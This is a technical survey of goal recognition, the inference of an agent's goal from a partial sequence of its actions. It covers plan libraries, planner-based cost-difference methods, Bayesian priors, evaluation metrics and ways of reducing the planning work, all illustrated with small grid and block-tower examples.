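# Inferring an agent's goals from its actions: planning, learned policies and goals that change

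## What goal recognition is and how it is scored

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from some of its actions. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and the system that observes it and infers the goal is called the recogniser. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) uses a typical example, a service robot that shares a kitchen with someone cooking. The robot should fetch the right utensils without interrupting the cook or waiting for instructions, so it has to guess the dish from what the cook has done so far.

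Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned a kitchen of this sort into a test problem. The cook is preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner. The recogniser can see the cook take any of 32 objects and use any of four appliances, but another 27 actions, such as making cereal, are hidden. If the input came from a camera, even the visible actions would first have to be identified from images. Turning images into labels such as "takes bread" is a separate task called activity recognition. Goal recognition traditionally starts from those labels and infers why the cook took the bread.

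### The problem and its assumptions

Most formulations of goal recognition can be written as a triple ⟨T, G, O⟩, as in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025). T describes the domain, i.e. the possible situations and the available actions. G is the list of candidate goals. O is the sequence of actions or states that the recogniser observed. The output is the goal in G that best explains O, or a probability for each goal in G.

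Methods differ mostly in their definition of "explains". In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) say that a goal explains the observations if at least one optimal plan for that goal contains the observed actions in the same order, even if other actions come between them. The plan a, b, c, d, e, a fits the observations b, d, a but not b, d, c, because c comes before d in the plan. Amado and colleagues instead measure how far the observations are from behaviour learned for each goal.

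In *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025) state the assumptions that the list of goals is exhaustive and that the goals exclude one another. If the cook is baking a birthday cake, a recogniser whose list contains only breakfast, lunch and dinner will still divide all its probability among those three meals.

How much an agent's actions reveal about its goal also depends on its attitude to the recogniser. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) adopts two terms from earlier work. In "keyhole" recognition, the agent is unaware of the recogniser, or at least does nothing to help it. In "intended" recognition, the agent cooperates by acting in ways that make its purpose clear, like a cook who holds out an empty bowl to the robot. In a third setting, which researchers call adversarial, the agent obstructs recognition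 by hiding actions or adding misleading ones. One of Ramírez and Geffner's test problems features a hacker who may break into, vandalise or steal from a set of servers. A hacker has good reason to mislead, but the observations in that test come from efficient plans with no deception, so in practice it is a keyhole problem.

### Plan libraries

Early systems matched actions against a plan library, a hand-written catalogue of the ways to reach each goal. Kautz and Allen (1986), in *Generalized Plan Recognition*, gave this approach a formal logical basis, and Kautz's later chapter illustrates it with four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. In this library, hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, while robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank. If someone gets a gun, the recogniser infers that the person is either hunting or robbing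 a bank, because it assumes that the library lists every activity that can involve getting a gun. If the same person also goes to a bank, it infers robbery, because it favours one activity that explains both observations over two unrelated ones. It would therefore mistake a hunter who stops to cash a cheque on the way to the woods for a bank robber.

Kautz accepted that his method, which relies on a catalogue of plans, suits only domains where someone can list in advance all the ways of achieving a goal. This limits it to stereotyped behaviour, so it could not match a new way of making an omelette to any plan in the catalogue. The logical version also cannot take into account that hunting is more common than bank robbery, and Kautz conceded that probabilistic methods have the advantage there. Ramírez and Geffner add that it is unclear how to combine separate plans for two goals into one plan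 that achieves both. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, describes library methods as very fast and accurate, but also notes that writing the libraries takes a lot of labour and domain knowledge. Ramírez and Geffner avoided the need for a library by describing only what each action requires and changes, and having a planner construct the plans.

### A small grid

A single grid can introduce the terms used in the planning methods and the learning methods that followed them. The agent starts at the asterisk and is heading for A, B, C or D.

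```
A  .  B  .  C
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  *  .  D
```

A state is everything that matters at one moment, here just the agent's cell. An action changes the state, here by moving the agent one cell up, down, left or right. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. If each move costs 1, the lowest plan cost is 6 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C and 2 for D. B has one lowest-cost plan, straight up, while A has fifteen, because four moves up and two moves left can come in any order.

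Suppose the recogniser observes two moves, both up. Goals A, B and C each have a shortest plan that starts with those moves. D is on the bottom row, so an agent heading for D would have wasted both moves.

Learning methods model the same grid as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a, s′). If the floor is slippery, for example, "up" might work 90% of the time instead of always, as it does on a dry floor. The reward function encodes the goal, so four candidate goals make four processes that differ only in which cell gives the reward.

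A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A Q-function Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. Amado and colleagues set the reward for reaching the goal at 100 and discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the agent receives the reward on the move into the goal cell, the ideal Q-function for B gives "up" a value of 72.9 at the start. It gives "left" a value of about 59.0, because going left adds two steps.

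Bayes' rule turns a model of behaviour into probabilities over goals:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′)

Here P(G) is the prior, the probability of goal G before any observation, P(O | G) is the probability of the observations if G is the goal, and the sum runs over all candidate goals. Suppose the agent chooses at random, with equal probability, among the moves that bring it closer to its goal. Two moves up then have probability 1 if the goal is B, 1/4 if it is A, 1/4 if it is C, and 0 if it is D. With equal priors, B has probability 2/3 and A and C have 1/6 each, because the moves are most likely if the goal is B. If the agent went to A six times as often as to B, the prior would make A more probable than B despite the two moves up.

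Inverse reinforcement learning also reasons backwards from behaviour, but it usually starts from many complete episodes and looks for an unknown reward function. Given a few hundred walks across the grid, it might find that the agent favours the left-hand column or avoids turning. A goal recogniser works from part of one episode and a list of possible goals. Amado and colleagues consider learning rewards redundant for this purpose, since goal recognition only requires predicting how an agent heading for B would behave, without explaining why. The two approaches overlap, though. Some systems learn the agent's rewards first and then recognise its goal, and Shamir and colleagues count inverse planning among the names under which researchers have studied goal recognition.

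### Scores, and two meanings of accuracy

A recogniser may return one goal or several that tie for first place, and much of the difference between scores lies in how they treat ties. In each test problem, the true goal is a true positive if the recogniser returns it and a false negative if it does not. A wrong goal is a false positive if the recogniser returns it and a true negative if it does not. Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the totals:

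- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of returned goals that are right.
- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of true goals that the recogniser returned.
- The F-score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The definition of "accuracy" varies more between papers. Ramírez and Geffner report the share of problems in which the true goal is among the top-ranked goals. Amado and colleagues use the standard machine learning definition, (TP + TN) divided by the number of candidate goals, which also gives credit for each wrong goal ranked below the top. Nageris and colleagues do the same, while *ODGR* (2024), a paper on changing goal lists, returns to counting how often the true goal has the highest likelihood. This report calls Ramírez and Geffner's measure top-rank accuracy and Amado and colleagues' measure per-goal accuracy. Since every problem has exactly one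 true goal, top-rank accuracy equals recall when a tie for first place counts as a hit.

The grid shows how far the two can diverge. In each of three test problems the agent moves up twice, but its true goal is A in the first, B in the second and C in the third. A filtering recogniser returns every goal that has a compatible cheapest plan, so it always answers A, B and C. A Bayesian recogniser with the probabilities worked out above always answers B.

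| Recogniser | Top-rank accuracy | Recall | Precision | F-score | Per-goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (A, B and C) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian (B only) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With the same answers to the same problems, filtering wins easily on top-rank accuracy but loses on per-goal accuracy. A recogniser that always returned the whole list would have perfect top-rank accuracy, so Ramírez and Geffner also report how many goals tie for first place. In their test with towers of lettered blocks that spell one of 20 words, a recogniser that saw a tenth of the actions always ranked the true word first, but on average five other words tied with it. Per-goal accuracy can be too generous to short answers, because it gives credit for each wrong goal the recogniser leaves out. A single wrong answer scores 0.5 with four candidates and 0.9 with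 twenty.

Published results show the same reversal. On a block-stacking task with a tenth of the actions visible, one of Amado and colleagues' learned recognisers has an accuracy of 0.90, with precision and recall both at 0.80. Those figures fit ten problems with four candidate goals each, where the recogniser gets eight right and still scores 0.5 on each of the two it gets wrong. Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method has an accuracy of 0.44 on the same task, a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.90. On Ramírez and Geffner's own measure, it would have scored 0.90 against the learned recogniser's 0.80. Its precision is low because it returns tied goals, an average of 3.6 per problem (recall divided by precision). The accuracy of 0.44 fits a count over five candidate goals, not the four that the paper describes. Precision and recall do not depend on that count, so they are safer to compare.

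Even precision is computed in more than one way. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) computes the chance of picking the true goal at random from the returned set in each problem, then takes the mean across problems. If a recogniser returns only the true goal in one problem, and the true goal with two wrong ones in another, this mean is 0.67. Pooling the four returned goals, two of which are correct, gives 0.50.

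Nageris and colleagues also measure confidence, as the gap between the two highest probabilities divided by the highest. Confidence is zero for a tie. For the Bayesian recogniser on the grid it is 0.75, including on the two problems it gets wrong.

### How much the recogniser sees

Observability is the share of the agent's actions that the recogniser receives. Ramírez and Geffner set the usual levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% by sampling actions at random from a complete plan. Shamir and colleagues also cut the sequence off after a given share of its length, which is closer to the situation of a robot that has to act before the agent has finished.

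The percentage of actions observed is therefore not very informative unless we also know how those actions were selected. Suppose an agent on the grid reaches C by moving up four times and then right twice. The first half of that path is three moves up, which leave A, B and C all possible. Three moves drawn at random from the six include at least one move right four times out of five, and seeing both up and right moves leaves only C. The rest of the time, all three are moves up, and A, B and C all remain possible.

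Missing actions also differ from noise. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, call an observation sequence noisy if it contains actions that may not be part of a plan for the goal, for example because a sensor gave a false reading. A sequence can be both incomplete and noisy. Shamir and colleagues say that inconsistent benchmarks and evaluation protocols still fragment the field. Two papers that report "accuracy at 30%" may well define both "accuracy" and "30%" differently.

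### Worst-case distinctiveness

Some problems are hard for every recogniser because the agent's efficient routes to different goals begin with the same steps. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure of this called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps an agent on an optimal path can take before its goal becomes clear. On the grid it is 4, because an agent can walk four steps up the middle column to the top row and still be heading for A, B or C. The goal becomes clear only when the agent makes a fifth move or stops there. This worst case need not be typical. If an agent heading for A moves left first, its goal is clear immediately.

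Nageris and colleagues report the measure for their own test problems, which they chose to be ambiguous. In two grid worlds without obstacles, the goal can stay hidden for 6 of the 9 steps of an optimal plan. In a third, which has lava to avoid, it can stay hidden for 5 of 11 steps. For a simulated robot arm that reaches for one of several spheres, the figure rises from 1 step with two spheres to 4 with three and 7 with four. They note that some of these problems may be impossible to disambiguate at 10% or 30% observability, so a low score there may reflect the layout more than the method.

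The limit applies only to certainty, so a recogniser can still guess the goal earlier. On the grid, B is the best guess after two moves up, and will often be right. The measure also assumes that the agent wastes no steps and that the recogniser sees all of them. An agent that takes extra steps can stay ambiguous for longer. For recognisers that miss some steps, *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* redefines the measure as the number of steps before the observed part of the path reveals the goal, and looks for sensor placements that would lower it.

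Keren and colleagues were mainly interested in changing the environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. On the grid, two walls would achieve this, one on each side of the middle column, running from the top down to a gap at the bottom row. An agent bound for A must then go left on its first move and an agent bound for C must go right, while the shortest plan for every goal stays the same length. The longest remaining overlap is the two moves to the right shared by C and D, so worst-case distinctiveness falls from 4 to 2.

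## Finding the goal with a planner

A person can list the shortest plans on a five-by-five grid by hand, but a kitchen with 63 actions has far too many plans to list. Ramírez and Geffner therefore used a planner, a program that takes a start state, a set of actions and a goal, and finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, if possible an optimal one. Their 2009 method uses the planner to rule out goals, and their 2010 method uses it to give each goal a probability.

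### The STRIPS model

Both methods describe the domain in STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. A STRIPS problem has four parts, ⟨F, I, A, G⟩. F is a set of fluents, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "block T is on the table". I contains the fluents that are true at the start, and G those that must be true at the end. A is the set of actions, and each action a comes with three lists:

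- Pre(a), the fluents that must be true before the agent can do a
- Add(a), the fluents that a makes true
- Del(a), the fluents that a makes false

To pick up block T, for example, the agent needs an empty hand, and T must be on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards the agent is holding T, and those three fluents are false. Each action also has a cost, which Ramírez and Geffner set to 1 unless they say otherwise, so the lowest-cost plan is usually the shortest.

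The older plan libraries also fit this scheme. Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, a companion paper written in 2009, translate a library into STRIPS actions that start and finish each of its tasks. These actions have zero cost, so the planner never rejects a listed plan for being too long. The reverse translation does not work in general, which is one reason to consider the planning model more general.

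### Turning observations into goals

A plan satisfies the observations if it contains all of them in the order they were observed. Formally, the plan a₁, …, aₙ satisfies the observations o₁, …, oₘ if there is a strictly increasing function f such that, for every j, the action at position f(j) of the plan is oⱼ. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The recogniser observes the agent's move from A to B and a later move from F to G, but none of the moves in between. At least one shortest route to I and at least one to K contain both observed moves, but no shortest route to C does, so only I and K remain as possible goals.

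Planners accept goals, not observations, so the 2009 method translates one into the other:

1. For each observed action a, add a new fluent pₐ, which means "the plan has accounted for this observation". It is false at the start.
2. Add a copy of a with the same preconditions and effects, except that the copy also makes pₐ true.
3. If the recogniser saw action b just before a, make p_b a precondition of the copy. The plan can then account for the observations only in the order in which they came.
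4. Add all the new fluents to the goal G, and call the extended goal G′.

If an action appears twice in the observations, the second occurrence gets a new name. Every plan for G′ is then a plan for G that satisfies the observations, and the planner fills in any actions the recogniser did not observe.

Let c(G) be the cost of the cheapest plan for G. Since a plan for G′ also achieves G, c(G′) can never be lower than c(G). Ramírez and Geffner proved that some optimal plan for G satisfies the observations exactly when

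c(G′) = c(G)

So a goal G remains a candidate if the plan can meet the extra goals at no extra cost. If c(G′) is higher than c(G), the observed actions would have been a detour on the way to G, which an agent that never wastes a step would not have taken.

The planner first computes c(G). It then looks for a plan for G′ that costs no more than c(G), and abandons any partial plan whose estimated total cost exceeds that bound. This second search required small changes to the planner's code. The observations do not make the problem fundamentally harder. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that finding the lowest-cost plan that fits them is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, as is ordinary planning.

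The translation also handles other kinds of evidence. If the recogniser observes a fact instead of an action, the modeller can add a dummy action that requires that fact and changes nothing. If the recogniser always sees certain actions when they happen, the modeller can delete the ones it did not see. For example, if a kitchen sensor always registers the fridge door opening and has registered nothing, the modeller can delete the action "open fridge", which rules out many plans for making an omelette.

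### Year, yeast or tray

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with six lettered blocks in a single tower. From top to bottom, the blocks are S, T, A, R, E and Y. The agent is going to rebuild them into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray" from the top down. It can lift only one block at a time, and each lift and each placement counts as one action. The recogniser sees three actions:

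1. The agent lifts T off A.
2. The agent lifts R off E.
3. The agent picks T up from the table.

The shortest plan for "year" takes 14 actions, two for each of seven moves. The order of the starting tower forces six of the moves, and the last puts Y on top. "Year" has no T, so an agent building that word would put T aside and leave it there. The third observation adds actions to the plan, so the method rules out "year". The shortest plan for "yeast" also takes 14 actions. T belongs at the bottom of that tower, so the plan puts it on the table once and builds on it. Picking T up again after R has moved adds actions, so the method rules out "yeast" as well.

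In "tray", T belongs on top of R. The agent has to put T aside while it takes the old tower apart, then pick T up again at the end. All three observations fit a lowest-cost plan, so "tray" is the only word left. Ramírez and Geffner also give its cost as 14. With the standard block actions the cost is 16, since A, R and T must each move twice. The result is the same either way, because the test compares a goal's lowest cost with and without the observations, not with the costs of other goals.

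With fewer observations, the test often leaves several words. Over 778 problems of this type, each with about 20 candidate words, an average of 10.3 remained when the recogniser received a tenth of the actions, and 2.1 remained when it received half.

Suppose the recogniser also sees the agent pick up S from the table and put it down again. "Tray" does not contain an S, so both actions are wasted, and no optimal plan for "tray" includes them. The first three observations have already eliminated the other two words, so the method now rejects every goal on the list, including the true one. It treats an agent that wastes two actions in eighteen the same as one that moves blocks at random. Wasted actions affect the result only if the recogniser sees them, so seeing more actions can make the result worse.

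Ramírez and Geffner open their 2010 paper with an example of this kind, called Noisy Walk. An agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations and eventually reaches E by an indirect route. Straight moves have length 1 and diagonal moves have length √2. No shortest path to any of the six destinations fits the agent's route, so the 2009 test would reject them all.

### Two planner runs per goal

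The 2009 paper already suggested a remedy, which was to weight each goal by the extra cost c(G′) − c(G) instead of rejecting it whenever that cost is above zero. The 2010 method makes a slightly different comparison. For each goal, it runs the planner twice:

- c(G, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that satisfies the observations.
- c(G, ¬O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not.

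The cost difference is D = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O). A plan counts towards the second cost if it misses even one observation or has the observations in the wrong order.

A new translation makes both runs possible with an unmodified planner. It gives each observed action a a conditional effect, instead of adding copies of actions. The effect makes pₐ true if p_b is already true, where b is the observation just before a. The first observed action has no such condition. The fluent for the last observation becomes true only once the plan has completed the whole sequence in order. The goal is G plus that fluent in the first run, and G plus its negation in the second. In the blocks example, the first run must produce a tower and complete the sequence that ends with picking up T, while the second must produce the same tower without completing the sequence.

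Pereira compares this pair of runs to the "but-for" test of causation, which asks whether an event would have happened without its supposed cause. If the agent could have reached G more efficiently without the observed actions, G is a less convincing explanation for them.

To get from costs to probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent is exponentially less likely to follow a plan the more it costs:

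P(O | G) = α exp(−β c(G, O))

P(¬O | G) = α exp(−β c(G, ¬O))

The constant β is positive and sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. The agent's plan either satisfies the observations or does not, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes α. Substituting gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βD))

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior probability of each goal.

With β = 1, the likelihood is 0.88 when D is −2, 0.5 when D is 0, 0.12 when D is 2 and 0.02 when D is 4. D is negative if every optimal plan for G satisfies the observations, zero if only some do, and positive if none do. The 2009 test therefore keeps exactly those goals whose 2010 likelihood is at least 0.5. The 2010 method ranks the others instead of discarding them.

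In Noisy Walk, after six moves, the shortest route to destination A that fits the observed path has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2, and the shortest that does not has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1. The difference, D, is about 3.2 for A and 0.8 for C. With β = 1, that gives likelihoods of 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C is the better guess. By the eleventh move, the true destination, E, is the only likely one.

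Later research has kept this structure. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) also moves from accepting or rejecting goals to ranking them with Bayes' rule, but for tasks that break down into subtasks. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) use a similar translation to help a robot choose plans that make its own goal easy to recognise. They replace the difference with a ratio, c(G) / c(G, O), which equals 1 if the observations fit an optimal plan and falls as the detour gets longer. Two wasted steps lower the ratio more in a plan of 4 steps than in a plan of 40.

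### A worked example

Ramírez and Geffner use an example with three goals on a grid to explain their choice of comparison. The coordinates here are our addition. An agent starts at (0,0) and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per move. The goals are M at (0,4), L at (−3,4) and R at (3,4). The recogniser receives one observation, the agent's move up from (0,0) to (0,1).

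The cheapest plan for M costs 4 and starts with that move. To avoid the move, the agent would have to step sideways and later step back, which costs 6. The cheapest plans for L cost 7, and some of them start upwards while others start to the left. Avoiding the upward move therefore costs nothing, and the same is true of R. With β = 1 and equal priors:

| Goal | c(G, O) | c(G, ¬O) | D | Likelihood | Posterior |
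|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| L | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| R | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

M ranks highest because an agent heading for M has a reason to move up first, while an agent heading for L could just as well have gone left. The weight suggested in 2009 would not separate the goals, because the observation fits an optimal plan for all three, making c(G′) − c(G) equal to 0 for each. Persiani and Hellström's ratio is 1 for each, so it also leaves them tied.

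The choice of β has a limited effect on the posteriors here. As β approaches 0, all three likelihoods approach 0.5, so the posteriors approach the priors. As β grows, the likelihood for M approaches 1 while those for L and R stay at 0.5, so the posterior for M never exceeds 0.5.

### When one plan stands for all of them

The likelihood uses only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Ideally, P(O | G) would add up the probabilities of all the plans for G that fit the observations. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that they replace this sum with its largest term. If a goal has four lowest-cost plans and only one fits the observations, their formula gives a likelihood of 0.5, although counting all four would give about 0.25. They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and either the best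 plan of each kind is unique or the best plans of the two kinds differ in cost.

The condition about ties does not hold on a grid. Of the 35 shortest paths from (0,0) to L, 20 start upwards. If the agent is equally likely to take any of the 35, the likelihood of the first move is 20/35, or 0.57, instead of 0.5. This error is small and barely affects the result. If the agent takes only shortest paths, M has a posterior of 0.47 by either count.

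The error grows as the agent keeps moving up. The path to L can start with up to four upward moves and still be a shortest path, so D for L stays at 0. D for M also stays at −2. The cost-difference method therefore learns nothing from the second, third and fourth moves:

| Upward moves seen | Shortest paths to L that fit | Likelihood of L by counting | Posterior of M by counting | Posterior of M by cost difference |
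|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 35 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 10 of 35 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 4 of 35 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1 of 35 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

After four moves the agent is on M, but the cost-difference method still gives M less than an even chance of being the goal. Counting paths is not the only possible alternative, because real agents may not choose evenly among shortest paths. An agent that prefers to make all its upward moves first would take the same four steps on the way to L. But an agent that tosses a coin between up and left at each step would move up four times in a row only one time in sixteen, so the conclusion does not depend on one particular way of breaking ties. M ranks first throughout, so a score based only on the top goal would not reveal the problem. The low probability would matter for a robot that waits until it is 80% sure of the goal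 before acting.

But adding up many plans takes a lot of computation. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) discusses a method by Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea that generates a set of the best plans for each goal and sums their probabilities. Their method needed about 1,000 plans to get results comparable to those of the 2010 method, which needs two plans per goal.

### Where priors come from

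Bayes' rule also needs a prior probability for each goal, which the planner cannot supply. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, observe that almost every method allows for priors in theory but treats all goals as equally likely in practice. Ramírez and Geffner assumed equal priors in their 2010 experiments.

The simplest alternative is to set the priors by hand. Ramírez and Geffner (2011) do this in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, which extends the approach to agents that are uncertain about the world. In one test, someone searches drawers for item A, item B or both, and they assign these goals priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In another, the agent may want to print an article, have coffee or do both, and they set the prior for doing both to the product of the two separate priors. This assumes that wanting coffee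 is independent of wanting to print.

A recogniser that watches the same agent repeatedly can estimate priors for the agent's goals from past episodes. Gusmão and colleagues run a recogniser without priors on each past episode and add one to a goal's count each time the recogniser correctly identifies it. They then add one imaginary episode to every goal's count, so that no prior is zero. If four goals have counts of 7, 2, 1 and 0, their priors are 8/14, 3/14, 2/14 and 1/14. Somebody has to tell the system the true goal after each past episode, which may be easy when the agent is cooking dinner but hard when it is planning a burglary.

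Gusmão and colleagues tested this on block towers and three other domains, with ten past episodes per candidate goal. Their recogniser scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already achieved, rather than by cost differences. Landmarks are facts that every plan for the goal must make true at some point. With a tenth of the actions visible on the block towers, top-rank accuracy was 22% without priors. Adding priors raised it to 68% for an agent that always chose the same word and to 44% for one that chose its favourite word half the time.

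Priors did not always help. When every action was visible, they lowered accuracy for the second agent from 100% to 66%. Without priors, an average of 1.5 words tied for first place, and a tie that included the right word counted as a hit. With priors there were no ties, so the drop probably comes from the prior breaking ties in favour of more popular but wrong words. Picking one of the tied words at random would also have caused some of those mistakes.

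Priors can also come from facts about the goals themselves. *Predestination* (Krumm and Horvitz, 2006) predicts where drivers are going, using 7,335 trips by 169 people around Seattle. It divides the area into 1,600 squares, each one kilometre wide, and treats each square as a possible destination. Most of the prior comes from the driver's past destinations. If all of it did, a square the driver had never visited would have a prior of zero, and no evidence could raise it. The method therefore reserves some probability for squares near known destinations and some for the rest of the map, which it distributes according to ground cover, giving more to commercial districts than to lakes.

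The share set aside shrinks as the system records more trips. On the first day, a prior based only on past destinations was about 1.7 times as far from the driver's eventual pattern as the mixed prior, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Halfway through a trip, the full system's best guess was typically about three kilometres from the true destination, compared with about five for a guess based only on past destinations. The second comparison is weaker evidence about the priors because the full system also considered how efficiently the driver's route so far led to each square, a measure similar to a cost difference.

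A fixed prior and the cost difference both leave out some useful information. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who drinks two beers in front of the television and then gets up. The candidate goals are preparing a meal, watching television, taking a shower and using the toilet. A human observer would suspect the toilet. But none of the four goals requires beer, so the 28 actions of fetching and drinking it add the same cost to each. After those actions, the cost-difference method still gave each goal a probability of 0.25. The toilet and the shower then stayed tied until the person reached the toilet's location.

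To address this, Wilken and colleagues add a second model, trained on past behaviour, that estimates how often each fact about the current state goes with each goal. They average its probabilities with the planner's. In the beer example, the combined method ranked the toilet first after one step away from the couch, although with a probability of only 0.32. They had no data for this invented scenario, so they set the second model's numbers by hand. The example therefore shows that the combined method can use such information, but doesn't test how well it would learn it from data.

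### Six domains and three planners

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method on six domains, with equal priors and a cost of 1 for every action. Three came from their earlier paper: block words, a grid where the agent carries keys to open locked cells, and a logistics problem with trucks and a plane. They adapted the other three from other researchers' plan libraries: the hacker problem, the kitchen problem, and a campus problem where the recogniser infers a student's activity from changes of location.

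They compared three planner settings. HSP* always finds an optimal plan if it finishes, and had up to four hours per recognition problem. LAMA, which is faster but does not guarantee an optimal plan, ran in two modes. In "anytime" mode, it kept improving its plans for up to 240 seconds per problem. In "greedy" mode, it stopped at the first plan it found.

Each row of their results averages 15 recognition problems at one level of observability. The results at 50% were:

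| Domain | Average number of goals | Optimal: seconds | Optimal: true goal top | Anytime: seconds | Anytime: true goal top | Greedy: seconds | Greedy: true goal top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words | 20 | 1,423 | 100% | 242 | 100% | 53 | 54% |
| Grid with keys | 7.5 | 203 | 100% | 72 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| Hacker | 15 | 104 | 100% | 195 | 100% | 4.4 | 100% |
| Logistics | 10 | 813 | 100% | 239 | 100% | 5.4 | 100% |
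| Campus | 2 | 1.1 | 100% | 1.3 | 100% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 219 | 100% | 81 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% |

A goal counts as top here even if it ties with others. For block words, an average of 2.2 words tied for first when either the optimal planner or anytime LAMA was used. With greedy LAMA the average was 1.2, but in nearly half the problems the true word was not among the top words.

Block words has 20 goals, so each recognition problem requires 40 planner runs. The optimal planner took about 24 minutes to complete them, which is too long for a robot meant to hand over the next block. Anytime LAMA took about four minutes and ranked the true goal first just as often. On the hacker problems, it was slower than the optimal planner because it kept searching for better plans after finding good ones.

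The results with greedy LAMA show how much the method depends on accurate costs. A good explanation and a neutral one may differ by only two steps, as on the grid above. A planner that returns its first plan can easily exceed the optimal cost by more than that in one run but not the other, which changes D and therefore the ranking. On block words, greedy LAMA never ranked the true word first at 10% observability, and did so only 73% of the time even with every action visible. But in the grid, hacker and logistics domains, it was right every time from 50% observability upwards and took less than 14 seconds.

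Exact costs do not guarantee the right answer either. At 10% observability, the optimal planner ranked the true goal top in 75% of the grid problems, 88% of the kitchen problems and 90% of the logistics problems. Ramírez and Geffner explain that the observations may fit another goal better than the true one. If an agent happens to start its walk to L by moving up, even a recogniser with exact costs will rate M as more likely.

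Two features of the tests limit what we can conclude from the high scores. First, the samples are small. Rates of 54% and 75% are impossible with exactly 15 problems, so some rows must average over a different number. Second, in the block, grid, hacker and logistics domains, the observations came from optimal plans, so the agents behaved in line with the model's assumptions. Only the campus and kitchen problems used less efficient plans, and each of those problems had two or three candidate goals.

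## Reducing the planning work

The 2010 method runs the planner twice for each candidate goal, and every new observation changes both planning problems. With |G| goals and |O| observations, a recogniser that updates its guess after each observation needs 2|G||O| runs. In the test with lettered blocks and 20 candidate words, a robot watching a 14-action plan would need 560 runs, which would take more than five hours at the speed of the optimal planner in that test.

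Researchers have mostly reduced the planning work by doing as much of it as possible before the agent starts acting, and by replacing exact plan costs with approximations that take less computation.

### Using only the latest position

Most of the planning is unnecessary for inferring where someone is walking. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) simplified the cost difference in two steps, and *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) extended the proofs from graphs to continuous space.

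The first step returns to the weight that Ramírez and Geffner suggested in 2009, with c(G) in place of c(G, ¬O):

D₁ = c(G, O) − c(G)

Since c(G) does not depend on the observations, the planner can compute it once per goal in advance.

The second step uses the fact that an observation on a map is a location. Call the start s and the latest observed location n. The cheapest path through all the observed locations consists of a stretch from s to n and a stretch from n to the goal. The stretch from s to n costs the same amount, k, whatever the goal is, so D₁ = k + c(n, G) − c(s, G). Dropping k lowers the result equally for every goal and leaves their order unchanged:

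D₂ = c(n, G) − c(s, G)

Suppose the agent on the small grid from the first section has moved up twice:

| Goal | Cost from start | Cost from latest position | D₂ | D₁ | Original D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If some optimal plan for a goal does not fit the observations, that plan's cost is both c(G) and c(G, ¬O), so D₁ equals the original cost difference. The two differ only if every optimal plan for the goal fits, as for B. This difference can change the ranking only if the observations also fit an optimal plan for another goal. Here they fit optimal plans for A and C, so the original formula puts B first while the simpler ones leave A, B and C tied.

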